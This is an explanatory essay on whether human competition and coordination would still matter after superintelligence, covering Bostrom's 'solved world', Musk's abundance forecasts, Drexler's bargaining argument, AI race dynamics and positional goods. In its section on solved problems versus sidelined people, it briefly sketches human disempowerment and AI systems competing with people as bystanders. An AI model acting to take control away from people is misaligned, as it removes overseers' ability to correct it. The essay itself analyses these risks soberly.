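# Would human competition and coordination still matter after superintelligence?

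## What is a "solved world", and who expects one?

A solved world is a hypothetical future society that has developed nearly every useful technology the laws of physics allow and has overcome its practical and political problems. The phrase comes from *Deep Utopia* (2024), in which Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asks what people would live for once machines could do everything better than they can. People compete for things they cannot all have and coordinate to get things none of them can get alone. If machines supplied those things and did the work, much human rivalry and joint effort would lose its practical purpose. Elon Musk has predicted that a version of such a world is ten to twenty years away.

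People imagined a world of plenty long before computers. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Bostrom mentioned the Land of Cockaigne, a fantasy of endless food and rest, and the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted almost a century ago that people a hundred years on would be four to eight times richer and would scarcely need to work. Productivity did grow, but by Bostrom's rough estimate people work only about 25 percent less than they did then and have put most of the gain into consumption, much of it to keep up with their neighbours. Today's forecasts differ from Keynes's because his workers could still choose to work longer and buy more. If AI does every job better and more cheaply, Bostrom argues, people may still want more but will have no way of earning it, because hardly anyone would hire them.

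### Terms

Superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines it as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it is good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community can do things no individual could, but they don't qualify either, because they are too loosely integrated to count as a single intellect and they do many things badly. Since they are among the largest products of human coordination, the definition distinguishes superintelligence from anything people have achieved by working together.

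An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people it serves intend or value. Alignment is separate from how capable the system is and from whether its goals are just, since an aligned system could faithfully serve a tyrant. A civilisation is technologically mature when it has developed nearly every technology that is both possible and useful. Such a civilisation might still use its technology for war, so calling its world "solved" means that it also does not do this.

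Competition is a contest for something that the contestants cannot all have, as when two families bid for the same house. Coordination means that several parties fit their actions together so that all of them do better. Often each party acts sensibly for itself, yet all end up worse off than if they had acted together. Economists and philosophers call this a coordination problem. Suppose each commuter saves ten minutes by driving, whatever the others do. Everyone drives, the road jams, and they all arrive later than if most had taken the bus. The commuters lack a way to reach an agreement and hold one another to it.

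People also compete and cooperate for fun. They would still play a village football match however much was automated, because nothing outside the match depends on the score. The claim about solved worlds concerns contests and joint efforts where something else depends on the outcome, such as food, safety or the power to decide.

### From post-scarcity to a plastic world

*Deep Utopia* describes a series of increasingly strange societies. *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, starts with the kind found in most utopian literature, where scarcity and sickness persist but the government distributes resources fairly and everyone gets good, free health care. People there still need to coordinate, and they have become better at it.

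The Economist's review *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left for humans?* uses "post-scarcity" for a world in which AI does all economically valuable work at almost no cost. This definition combines two conditions, post-scarcity and post-work, that the philosopher Hammerton (2024) lists separately in a review titled *Deep Utopia*. Either can exist without the other. A country might produce plenty for everyone while its people still work to produce it. Another might automate every job but let the owners of the machines keep the output, leaving everyone else idle and poor.

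Bostrom regards the loss of jobs as the easier problem and calls it "shallow redundancy". The redundancy is deeper in a post-instrumental world, where human effort, paid or unpaid, no longer serves any practical purpose. Smith, a blogger at The Times of Israel, illustrates the difference with Bill Gates, who does not have to work but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. Hammerton reports examples from the book of technologies that would replace such effort, such as tiny robots that condition the body during sleep and brain editing that installs knowledge without study. Smith counts the post-instrumental world as the fourth level of utopia, which is consistent with the book's levels if the fairly governed society is the first. The Independent places it at technological maturity, years or millennia from now.

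The next stage is what Bostrom calls a plastic world, in which human nature itself becomes malleable. Alexander imagines inhabitants who change their surroundings as easily as the wallpaper on a computer screen and who can be immortal and twenty feet tall if they like. This is the most radical step for rivalry, because people could in principle remove the wish to outdo others, along with any other trait. Whether they would want to, and who would control the tools, are separate questions.

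A reviewer in Arena Magazine complains that Bostrom fills this world with humans who keep their old biology and desires. The reviewer argues that people who could change themselves would, and that a plastic world would belong mostly to non-biological minds and other new forms of life. The objection is plausible, and if it is right, the parties to any future competition may not be human, and what psychologists and historians know about human quarrels would be a weaker guide to theirs.

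### What Bostrom takes as given

Bostrom asks what life would be like if people developed superintelligence safely and ethically, governed it well, and made good use of it. He does not predict that any of this will happen.

In the Clearer Thinking interview, he listed the difficulties he had set aside to get to that question. He treats alignment as a technical problem for people who are good at mathematics and computer science. Governance is a broader problem, because even if every AI system does what its users want, some users will want to wage war on others or oppress them. Someone therefore has to make sure that most uses are good. He also listed the ethics of digital minds. Some AI systems may deserve moral consideration, and societies would have to work out which ones and act on the answer.

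What Bostrom calls governance is largely coordination. He told the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, that it has no clever solution and takes continuous effort by many people towards a more benevolent and cooperative world. The solved world scenario starts after this coordination has succeeded, perhaps at the most dangerous time to attempt it, so it isn't evidence that superintelligence makes coordination unnecessary.

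Greenberg asked Bostrom how the world might coordinate better. Bostrom thought that the arrival of advanced AI might itself produce a world coordinated at the highest level, which he calls a singleton. One actor might gain enough power to impose itself on everyone else, or new technology might make coordination problems easier to solve. Both outcomes would be singletons, but in the first, one party has won the competition and the others live with the result, so nobody has solved a coordination problem. For the present, Bostrom could offer only "little bits and bobs", because he reasoned that people would already have used any easier way.

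He has since added to the list of things that have to go right. In *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années*, an interview with the Swiss news site Watson, he described alignment as far from solved. He also wanted people to prevent the use of AI for autonomous weapons, cyberweapons and totalitarian surveillance, to stop AI-generated propaganda from manipulating citizens, and to spread the economic gains widely. He said the world is not especially peaceful, but offers better conditions for developing superintelligence than it did during the world wars or the Cold War. Every item after alignment requires governments or companies to forgo a possible advantage or share something they could keep.

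### What Musk and Bostrom now claim

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, states the optimistic forecast more bluntly than Bostrom does. In January 2026, on Peter Diamandis's podcast *Moonshots*, he told listeners not to worry about saving for retirement "in 10 or 20 years". Fortune (2026) reported that he expects AI and robotics to bring a world of zero scarcity, and that he admitted he is more optimistic than most. HousingWire quotes him as saying that saving will be irrelevant "if any of the things that we said are true". The journey would be "bumpy", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts Saving for Retirement Would Be Irrelevant in 10-20 Years*. *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) also reports his claim that money will become irrelevant.

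Musk repeated the point about money in June, saying in a video clip posted by Diamandis that it "will stop being relevant" (Rogelberg, 2026). The day after the clip was posted, SpaceX's stock-market listing made Musk the world's first trillionaire.

That is a stronger claim than Bostrom's. Money rations things that people cannot all have, so it becomes irrelevant only if nothing is left to ration. Musk seems to accept this consequence. *World's richest man Elon Musk says saving for retirement will soon be 'irrelevant'* (Nguyen, 2026) quotes him describing a future in which everyone can "have whatever they want". Bostrom rejects that consequence. He told Greenberg that a solved world need not satisfy every preference, and that some of its inhabitants would still want more money. He claims only that they could not get it by working.

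Musk has also said little about how the output would reach people. He speaks of a "universal high income", but when basic income came up on *Moonshots*, Gizmodo reported, he hesitated, seemed unwilling to give government any role, and moved on to retirement savings. Cheap production alone would not give everyone an income. Somebody has to pay it, and somebody has to set the amount and keep to it when the payers object. Musk's forecast leaves out these political problems. He also has a commercial interest in the forecast, since his companies build AI and robots.

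Bostrom has been vaguer about dates. He told Greenberg that advanced AI looked fairly close and that a solved world might follow soon after, if things went well. On *Interesting Times*, a New York Times podcast quoted in the newsletter The AI Philosopher, he argued that people could easily adapt to life without work, given some cultural change. He pointed to young children, who play and invent things and seem to have good lives, and to retired people with money and good health, who travel, play golf and see their grandchildren.

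The newsletter's author calls this freeloading. Children can play because adults supply the food and running water, and retired people have already done their years of work. This is not a very strong objection to a world of machines, because nobody there would be working to support the idle (unless the machines themselves have interests). But Bostrom doesn't discuss a difference between the two examples. Retired people vote, own property and can move house, while young children do none of this and depend for their good lives on the goodwill of people they cannot overrule.

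Bostrom is optimistic, but he does not predict success. Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk We Have to Take* quotes him telling Wired that he was a "fretful optimist", excited about the possible gains and aware that things could really go wrong. He was defending a working paper on what would be best for people alive now. He reasons that they would all die without advanced AI, so building it could raise their life expectancy even at considerable risk. A person can accept that argument and still think a solved world is unlikely.

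### The claim in six premises

Musk and Bostrom each supply parts of an argument that superintelligence will leave human competition and coordination without practical purpose. The argument holds only if six things are true.

1. Production becomes nearly free. Machines turn out goods and services so cheaply that everyone could have them in quantity. This is the core of Musk's forecast.
2. What remains scarce is not worth fighting over. Some things will not multiply, among them positional goods, whose value depends on having more or better than others have. The premise allows for that and holds that such prizes are too small to justify a serious conflict.
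3. AI can make and enforce agreements. Where interests still clash, AI systems find terms that every side prefers to a fight, and they see to it that the sides keep them.
4. No new rivals arise. Once the contest is over, no state, company or AI system grows strong enough to reopen it.
5. There is room for differing values. People who disagree about religion, justice or the treatment of digital minds can live by their convictions without having to stop others from living by theirs.
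6. Humans keep control of the result. If they come to dislike the arrangement, they can change it.

Free production makes it more plausible, but not certain, that what people still compete over will matter little. Two governments with all the energy and food they could use might each still want to be the one that nobody can attack. But if AI could enforce any bargain, people might go on disagreeing over a great deal without harming one another. Bargains would also need little enforcement if nothing were worth a fight. The argument can therefore hold even if one premise, low stakes or reliable agreements, is somewhat weak, provided that the other is strong.

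The absence of new rivals has no such substitute, because every other condition on the list could hold for a decade and then fail when somebody found a way to grow faster than the rest.

Room for differing values is harder to assess, because it depends on what people want from one another as well as for themselves. Bostrom suggests that people who want real danger could have zones where no machine would rescue them. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asks whether the law should allow such zones if a climber there could fall into a crevasse, regret the choice and call for help in vain. More robots will not settle this, because the inhabitants would have to agree on a rule, or divide into places with different rules and agree on the borders. Alexander, who remarks that Bostrom barely touches on politics, expects such questions to remain open however obsolete material concerns become.

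Bostrom commits himself to less than the full list. He assumes that production is cheap and that people govern superintelligence well, and the second assumption covers much of the premises about agreements, rivals and control. He does not argue for these assumptions in *Deep Utopia*, so agreeing with the book is no reason to believe them.

### Solved problems or sidelined people

What it means to say that competition and coordination "lose their point" depends on whether humans keep control. The residents' committee in a block of flats might stop meeting because the building is in good repair and the neighbours get on, so there is nothing to discuss. It might also stop because a new owner takes every decision and ignores the committee's letters. If the residents later wanted something changed, calling a meeting would help only in the first case.

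A world with superintelligence might have no wars or hard bargaining for either of two reasons. People might have settled what used to divide them, while keeping the ability to reopen the settlement, or their victories and agreements might no longer affect what happens. The second condition is usually called disempowerment, the loss of human influence over events, and it can come suddenly or gradually. It need not be unpleasant. In one of Alexander's sketches of deep utopia, a benevolent superintelligence runs the world and grants every wish, and he does not say whether its subjects could dismiss it. They might live like Bostrom's comfortable pensioners or like his happy children.

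A post-instrumental world is hard to reconcile with the premise that humans remain in control. In such a world, by definition, human effort serves no practical purpose, and that includes the effort of governing, negotiating and supervising AI. Machines would do those jobs better too, so handing them over would look efficient. People who did so would have solved the problem of government, but they would no longer take part in governing. To stay in control, humans would have to keep some decisions for themselves even though a machine could make them more skilfully.

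Bostrom does seem to reserve one such decision for humans. He told Greenberg that somebody will have to decide what we want from the future, and that he hopes they will read his book first. He said this could be people in an AI laboratory, a government, or a deliberation that includes all of humanity. Which of these it is matters a great deal to anyone outside the laboratory or the government.

Competition could continue even if humans were disempowered. Several AI systems with different aims could keep bargaining and fighting with one another, with people as bystanders or as part of what the systems were competing over.

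## Would abundance make winning not worth the risk?

If everyone could become enormously rich, a party that fought for a larger share would risk a great deal for a small extra benefit. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, uses this idea to argue that AI could remove much of the reason for rivalry. He presented the argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk at a conference in London, and returned to it in an August 2024 blog post with the same title. The title refers to a Pareto improvement, the economists' term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. If he is right, material resources at least would not be worth a serious conflict.

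Drexler starts with two parties who divide a fixed stock of resources, so whatever one gains, the other loses. If the stock grows by half, both can gain, but a party that takes 90 percent of it leaves the other poorer than before. If the stock grows 1,000-fold, even a party with a tenth of it becomes far richer than it is today.

He also assumes that people's preferences are satiable, in the sense that extra resources matter less to them the more they already have. He represents this with a logarithm, so each doubling of wealth is worth the same. For example, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is as good as going from $100 million to $200 million. People with linear preferences would gain the same from every extra unit.

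If value is logarithmic, the reward for greed stays the same as the stock grows, but a greedy party puts more at risk. Moving from half of the stock to 90 percent multiplies a party's resources by 1.8 and adds 0.59 to their value (the natural logarithm of 1.8), however large the stock is. Drexler's 2024 post adds in a note that most people would work much harder to double their present income than to double a life-changing windfall, so the second doubling looks even smaller to them now. The argument is stronger if he is right, but it doesn't depend on this claim.

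### What odds would justify a gamble?

Drexler's assumptions imply how likely victory would have to be before a party should fight for everything, though he does not give a figure. Suppose a state has resources of 1 today, and it and its rival will soon have 1,000 to divide. On a logarithmic scale of value, today's level is worth ln 1 = 0, a guaranteed half is worth ln 500 = 6.21, and everything is worth ln 1,000 = 6.91. The state can accept half, or it can try to take everything and stay at today's level if it fails. With a chance of success p, the attempt is worth 6.91 × p, which is more than 6.21 only if p is above about 90 percent.

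A state with linear preferences would value half at 500 and everything at 1,000, so it should gamble once its chance of success passes about 50 percent.

The same calculation for stocks of other sizes gives these minimum chances of success:

| Future stock to divide (the state's present resources = 1) | Logarithmic value | Linear value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 25% |
| 10 | 70% | 44% |
| 100 | 85% | 49% |
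| 1,000 | 90% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 50% |

The first row describes two equal states whose combined resources grow by half, from 2 to 3. Abundance makes both kinds of state more cautious at first, but a linear state never demands odds better than even. (In Drexler's own example the two parties' combined resources grow 1,000-fold. If they start out equal, the stock is 2,000 times what each has now, and the logarithmic threshold is 91 percent.)

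A thousandfold expansion is a large assumption. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that technology raised average incomes by around 1 percent a year over the last century, which compounds to a factor of 2.7. If AI produced another century of such growth in a decade and did nothing else, two equal states would have 5.4 units to divide, and the logarithmic threshold would be only 59 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect abundant AI and robot labour to add dramatically to that growth, but they do not give a multiple.

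The parties must also foresee the whole expansion and treat it as a single decision, as Drexler acknowledges. He puts world economic growth at 3.5 percent a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take about 200 years, and no government plans that far ahead. A thousandfold increase is roughly ten doublings, and even if growth were much faster, governments might consider only one doubling at a time. Two equal states that did so would each gamble at any odds better than even.

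The threshold also depends on how the winner treats the loser. If either state could be relied on to leave the loser a tenth of the new stock, the logarithmic threshold would fall from 90 percent to 73. If the winner left a quarter, it would fall to 63. In both cases the size of the stock makes no difference, because only the ratios between the outcomes count. A contest is therefore more tempting to enter when the winner is expected to be merciful. If defeat instead left the loser with a tenth of what it has today, the threshold would rise to 92 percent.

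### A race between two states

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply similar reasoning to the United States and China. They expect that, by default, such states will compete for a greater share of the world's resources, perhaps by sabotaging each other. But if cooperation helped the world reach abundance safely, a state could expect more in absolute terms by settling for a smaller share than by trying to win.

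This version works even for states with linear preferences, because a race may destroy what the racers are competing for. Suppose a race to superintelligence carries a one in five chance of a disaster that leaves both states no better off than today. For racing to be worthwhile, a linear state would need a 62 percent chance of winning if no disaster happened. A state with logarithmic preferences should not race at all. Even if it were certain to win without a disaster, racing would be worth only 0.8 × 6.91 = 5.53, less than the 6.21 it could get by sharing. In this example, such a state should not race if the chance of disaster is above 10 percent, and a real disaster could leave both states much worse off than they are now.

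The weak point is the assumption that a state that holds back is sure to get half. It gets half only if its rival holds back too. If the rival races, the cautious state may be left with today's resources, worth 0, whereas racing would have given it an even chance of winning, worth 3.45. Both states could strongly prefer sharing and still race because each expected the other to.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, but they worry more about this kind of fear. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang's warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. By the calculation above, a state that could have half of an enormous stock would be foolish to take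 such a risk, but the officials in the warning do not think a half share is available to them.

Whether the two countries are racing is disputed. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has allowed exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States, but think it might start trying if it came to believe American talk of a race.

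Drexler hoped in 2018 that attitudes would change once powerful people took advanced AI seriously. He said that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would then look absurd, and that governments could turn to agreements experts had already drafted through unofficial diplomacy. Some leaders now take AI seriously, but not all of them have drawn his conclusion. Donald Trump, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and anyone who believes this has reason to try harder when the prize is larger.

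### Who would still want everything?

Satiable preferences are a reasonable assumption for personal consumption, since a person can use only so many houses and gains less from a second private spacecraft than from the first. But people also want resources for causes, some of which can always use more. Someone who thinks that twice as many happy lives are twice as good has linear preferences, and will value the second inhabited galaxy as much as the first. This is an unbounded view of the future's value, which MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, discusses separately from bounded views. A ruler who wants to settle as much of space as possible also has linear preferences, as does an AI system built to maximise the quantity of anything.

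Such ambitions would not soon exhaust the available resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that civilisation could reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars. They also think a star system may be easier to defend than to attack. Whoever settled one first might therefore keep it indefinitely, which gives a party with linear preferences a reason to settle star systems before others do.

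A single linear party can start a contest, but its presence does not necessarily prevent a deal. Suppose a linear state has a 60 percent chance of taking all 1,000 units. It would need about 600 units to stay peaceful. Its logarithmic rival, with a 40 percent chance, would accept as few as 16 rather than fight. Almost any division between those limits suits both, and the rival would find 400 units nearly as good as 500.

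Two linear states are a harder case. If each believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning, each will demand 600 units, and there are only 1,000. Two logarithmic states with the same inflated confidence would each settle for 63. This may be the best feature of Drexler's argument, because governments often overrate their chances in war, and satiable preferences leave a lot of room for that mistake. (Even when a deal exists that both sides prefer to war, they may fail to reach it, for reasons that have little to do with how much there is to share.)

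The decision-maker's preferences are the ones that count. A country's citizens might be delighted with a hundredth of what is available, while their ruler wants all of it to secure a place in history.

### Shares and absolute amounts

So far we have assumed that each party cares about how much it would have, and that its rival's share matters only because it leaves less for the party itself. A party that fears domination will also compare its share with its rival's. If the stock is 1,000 times today's resources and the rival takes 900, the party still has 100 times today's resources, but the rival can build nine drones for every one the party builds.

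MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how this could happen without a war. The Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so the first country to build industry in space could turn a temporary lead in technology into an enormous material advantage. It might then dominate every other country without making any of them poorer in absolute terms. Everyone could even end up wealthier, though the countries that had lost their independence might not consider themselves better off.

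If a party cares only about its share, growth doesn't affect its decision. Half of the stock is worth half as much as all of it whether the stock is 3 or 3 million, so the party should gamble its half for the whole at anything better than even odds. It might still accept an equal division, but Drexler makes the stronger claim that one party could take a large share and everyone would still be far ahead. In his example, billionaires could build starships while the world's poorest people had only orbital spacecraft. A party worried about its safety could not accept such an unequal division so easily.

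Drexler acknowledged this in the talk, saying that people object to others' wealth and security because the owners tend to use them at everyone else's expense. In his 2024 post, he concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". He thinks the solution is defence. Weapons that one side builds for protection often look threatening to the other, which then arms itself too, but systems that could only defend would let both sides stop. He says in the post that such stability is possible even when one side has far more resources than the other, but he leaves a full discussion of security for another occasion. This is a large gap, because the argument for unequal shares depends on this claim.

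Other writers expect AI to make defence harder. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it could locate a country's missile submarines or make its nuclear deterrent useless by shooting down every missile. James Fearon, a political scientist whom they cite, thinks countries would defeat such efforts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Even a mistaken fear could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis. States that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes attacked first. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that this could happen with AI, since China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly.

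Rapid growth would make sharing more attractive to parties with limited wants, but it would also add to the fear, because even a small delay would be dangerous to anyone who does not trust the leader. A thousandfold expansion over ten years means doubling about every year, so a state two years ahead of an otherwise equal rival would have four times its resources. If the expansion took ten months, a two-year lead would be overwhelming.

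### Have richer societies fought less?

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that rising incomes seem to reduce the likelihood of war, citing some historical evidence from Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace*. They suggest that as people get richer, they will give up a growing fraction of their wealth to avoid a catastrophe. This is a stronger assumption than Drexler's logarithmic preferences, under which people would give up the same fraction at every level of wealth.

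Civil wars have also been more common in poor countries than in rich ones. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to income, because war makes countries poor and poor governments struggle to police their territory. A common explanation is that people with good jobs have more to lose by joining a rebellion. That effect might disappear if automation ended the need for human workers. Rebels would then have no wages to give up, though they could still risk losing other income.

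The richest states have not been the most peaceful. In *Why Nations Still Fight*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2025) compiled 88 wars and military interventions since 1945 and found that the United States had started the most, followed by Russia. A high standard of living therefore doesn't guarantee that a country will avoid aggression, though this doesn't show that wealth causes it, because powerful countries have more opportunities to use force.

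Over a longer period, war among the strongest states became less frequent as the world grew richer. Lebow reports in *The Past and Future of War* (2010) that great powers spent 95 percent of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries fighting, 71 percent of the eighteenth, and only 29 percent of the years from 1815 to 1914. He attributes the decline mainly to changes in ideas. The wars of the twentieth century also make it hard to credit prosperity alone, since Europe's economies were closely integrated just before the First World War.

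All of this evidence comes from people who still had to work, and from differences in income far smaller than a thousandfold increase. It makes Drexler's argument more plausible but doesn't come close to testing it.

### What have states fought for?

Abundance would prevent few wars if states rarely fought for wealth. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), Lebow examined the motives of states that started wars. He studied wars between states from 1648 to 2008 that caused at least 1,000 combat deaths and involved at least one great or rising power. Of the roughly 150 interstate wars in the period, 93 met these criteria, and they had 107 initiators because some wars had several. He used historians' accounts and some original documents to judge why each initiator had gone to war. His categories were security, material interest, standing (a state's rank among other states), revenge, and other motives,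 such as leaders' domestic political reasons.

In a summary for E-IR, an international relations website, Lebow counts standing as a primary or secondary motive in 62 of the wars and revenge in another 11. If those groups do not overlap, only about 20 wars involved neither. Security and material interest were rarely the main motive. In the newer collection, Lebow also found very few uses of force since 1945 with an identifiable economic motive, and even fewer in which it was the main one.

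These figures depend heavily on the judgement of Lebow, who did the classifying himself and already had a theory that people seek esteem through their states' victories. A conquered province can bring revenue, safety and prestige at once, and rulers do not always record which they wanted most. In a roundtable on H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians, the reviewer Finney complained that Lebow's earlier book on the theory "flattens out" the particular explanations of individual cases.

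Lebow says he favoured other motives over standing wherever he could, and counted any war fought to preserve territory, independence or a regime as a war for security. He listed both security and standing as motives for the First World War, although he thought standing mattered more. These choices make it less likely that the result came entirely from his own theory, but another scholar might still arrive at quite different totals. The results also don't cover civil wars, or wars in which only weaker states took part.

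Another reason for caution is that a list of wars leaves out the disputes that ended peacefully. Money and territory are relatively easy to divide, so states may quarrel over them constantly but usually settle. If so, wealth could often cause rivalry but rarely great-power war. Abundance would then remove many of the disputes that states already settle, but fewer of those that have led to war.

Lebow's evidence also raises doubts about whether leaders would make the calculation Drexler relies on. Since 1648, states that started wars have won only about half of them and achieved their political goals in about a quarter. These states were not necessarily wrong to accept odds below 90 percent, because the stakes were far smaller than a thousandfold expansion. But Lebow found serious miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of the uses of force since 1945, and he thinks leaders often ignored information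 they already had. In his account of 1914, the Austrian chief of staff and his allies wanted war with Serbia whatever the consequences, because they saw the assassination of the Archduke as a challenge to their honour. Better advice might have shown them that they were likely to lose, but that is not a decisive objection for people who think honour requires facing danger.

Abundance would not give every state a higher rank, since one state can rise only if another falls. Lebow thinks that states can pursue standing without war, and that many governments have learned that war no longer brings it. He thinks the great powers mostly have not. Those powers would probably also lead a race to superintelligence.

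## What would stay scarce?

A good is scarce when people want more of it than there is. Superintelligence could end the scarcity of goods limited only by production cost, such as food, medicine and most machines. Energy, matter, land and time have physical limits, though superintelligence could push some of these limits back very far. It could do least about positional goods such as high rank.

Many things are scarce in several ways at once. A house by a lake takes labour and materials to build, it occupies a stretch of shore, and part of its charm may be that few other people have one. Robots could build the house for almost nothing, but the amount of shore would still be limited, and owning a house there would still be exclusive.

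### Goods that machines could multiply

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could bring enough material abundance to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes a world in which each person could afford the equivalent of hundreds of machine helpers.

Helpers on that scale would partly overturn an old distinction. In 1958 the economist Roy Harrod separated "democratic wealth", which everyone could have, from "oligarchic wealth", which only a minority could ever enjoy. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reports that Harrod counted mansions and private parks as oligarchic because they took so many servants to run. Robots could do the servants' work for everybody. But Harrod also listed fine old masterpieces and homes in the choicest part of New York, which robots would not make available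 to all, and part of what people envy in billionaires is scarce in the same way.

Goods can also cost almost nothing to copy and still have a price. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Post scarcity is bullshit* gives the example of software and films, which people must pay for or pirate at some legal risk. The law creates this scarcity, often to reward the people who make them. If AI did that work for free, there would be less reason to restrict copying, but the owners might still want the restrictions.

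### Energy, matter and place

The world uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or 19 trillion times as much. If energy use grows by 2 percent a year, it will equal the Sun's whole output in about 1,540 years (ln(1.9 × 10¹³) / ln(1.02)). Getting a thousand times as much out of every watt would delay that date by only 350 years.

Growth on Earth would have to stop much sooner. If energy use grew 2 percent a year, in about 460 years it would match all the sunlight that reaches the planet, and nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. 80,000 Hours describes the Earth's ability to release this heat as the physical limit hardest to engineer a way around. If a machine economy doubled its energy use every year, after 13 years it would produce as much heat as the Earth gets from the Sun, and the planet would become uninhabitable well before then.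 Even a hundredfold increase in energy use would add about 1 percent to the heat from sunlight. Each country's waste heat would warm all the others, so governments would need to agree on how much each could release, or on moving industry into space.

Leaving the solar system would not allow 2 percent growth to continue for long. After another thousand years, civilisation would need the output of about 400 million suns. A ship travelling at the speed of light would have gone only 1,000 light-years by then, and there are far fewer than 400 million stars within that distance. Growth would then have to slow to the pace at which civilisation could reach new stars.

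These limits would hardly matter for personal comfort. If 8 billion people divided the Sun's output equally, each would have about 2,400 times as much power as the whole world uses today. The limits would matter to people who value each additional unit of resources as much as the last, and to everyone if the population kept growing.

Places are harder to multiply than energy. Engineers could build new beaches or restore forests, perhaps quickly with the help of superintelligence. They could also build a perfect copy of Venice, but the city's history would still have taken place only in the original. For some visitors that history would be the whole reason to go, though others wouldn't care.

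### Why growth makes fixed things matter more

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which come only from the desire to be above others. He thought humanity could satisfy absolute needs completely, but that relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living. He still concluded that humanity might solve its economic problem within a hundred years if there were no major wars and no great increase in population. The hundred years are nearly up, as BI Norwegian Business School (2026) points out. His conclusion depends on treating relative needs as less important, and he gave little argument for doing so.

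The economist Fred Hirsch focused on these wants in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which introduced the term "positional goods". He contrasted a material economy, whose output can keep growing as technology improves, with a positional economy of things that are naturally scarce, socially scarce or spoiled by crowding. Hirsch never gave a short definition, but Tyssedal reconstructs one from the book: positional goods are scarce goods "fixed or near-fixed in supply", at least in the short or medium term, unless quality falls.

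Hirsch's meaning is wider than the usual one today. The economist Robert Frank uses "positional" for goods whose value depends relatively heavily on how they compare with others of their kind. A path to the sea is positional in Hirsch's sense because the shore is limited, even if no walker cares what other people have, but it isn't positional in Frank's sense because its value doesn't come from comparison. Tyssedal suggests calling Hirsch's wider group "fixed supply goods", which leaves "positional" for goods whose value comes from comparison. The difference matters because people who felt no envy would still compete for the shore.

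According to Hirsch, growth makes the problem worse because once people have food, clothing and shelter, they turn to things that used to be out of reach, such as a house in a pleasant suburb or a better job than most. The supply of many of these things does not grow with the economy.

Suppose a town has 100 families and ten houses by a lake. Each family has an income of 100 and spends 80 on ordinary goods, so it can bid up to 20 for a house. If incomes rise tenfold and each family doubles its spending on ordinary goods, it will have 840 of its 1,000 left to bid. Each family can then bid 84 percent of its income instead of 20 percent, but 90 families will still go without a lake house because there are only ten.

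People waste effort trying to outbid one another, for example by working longer hours. The high price itself is not wasteful, because the seller gets what the buyer pays. Hirsch describes two other possible results when too many people want a good of this kind. If nobody restricts access, the place fills up and becomes less pleasant, as a quiet resort does once crowds find it. If employers choose among applicants for the best jobs, everybody studies longer and the number of good jobs stays the same.

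In *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, Timothy Lee (2016) objects to the example of education. He calls Hirsch's definition "far too broad" and asks what the positional good is supposed to be when more and more jobs require a degree. Places at Harvard are limited, but education in general needn't be. On Tyssedal's account, the scarce good is the attractive job, and education is a means of getting it. Tyssedal accepts that ordinary education may now be so common that more of it no longer reduces its value much.

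If machines did every job better, much of this competition would end, because people would no longer study for years to win jobs or work longer hours to outbid their neighbours. But lakeside houses would still be scarce, and an auction would favour whoever had the most wealth when paid work ended. A family that started with less could not catch up by working. The competition might therefore waste less effort but cause more resentment.

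Equal incomes would make the auction fairer. Families who loved the lake could spend nearly everything on a house there, while others spent their money on front-row concert seats. Differences in taste would reduce the competition but not remove it if more than ten families cared most about the lake.

The supply of human company and attention is also nearly fixed. *What will be scarce?*, by the economist Alex Imas, argues that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more on things whose value comes partly from the human who provides them. In a summary of the argument, Velikov calls this a "relational sector" and says that rising incomes are part of the cause. People would spend more on human services because they were richer and wanted them more, as well as because those services had become relatively expensive.

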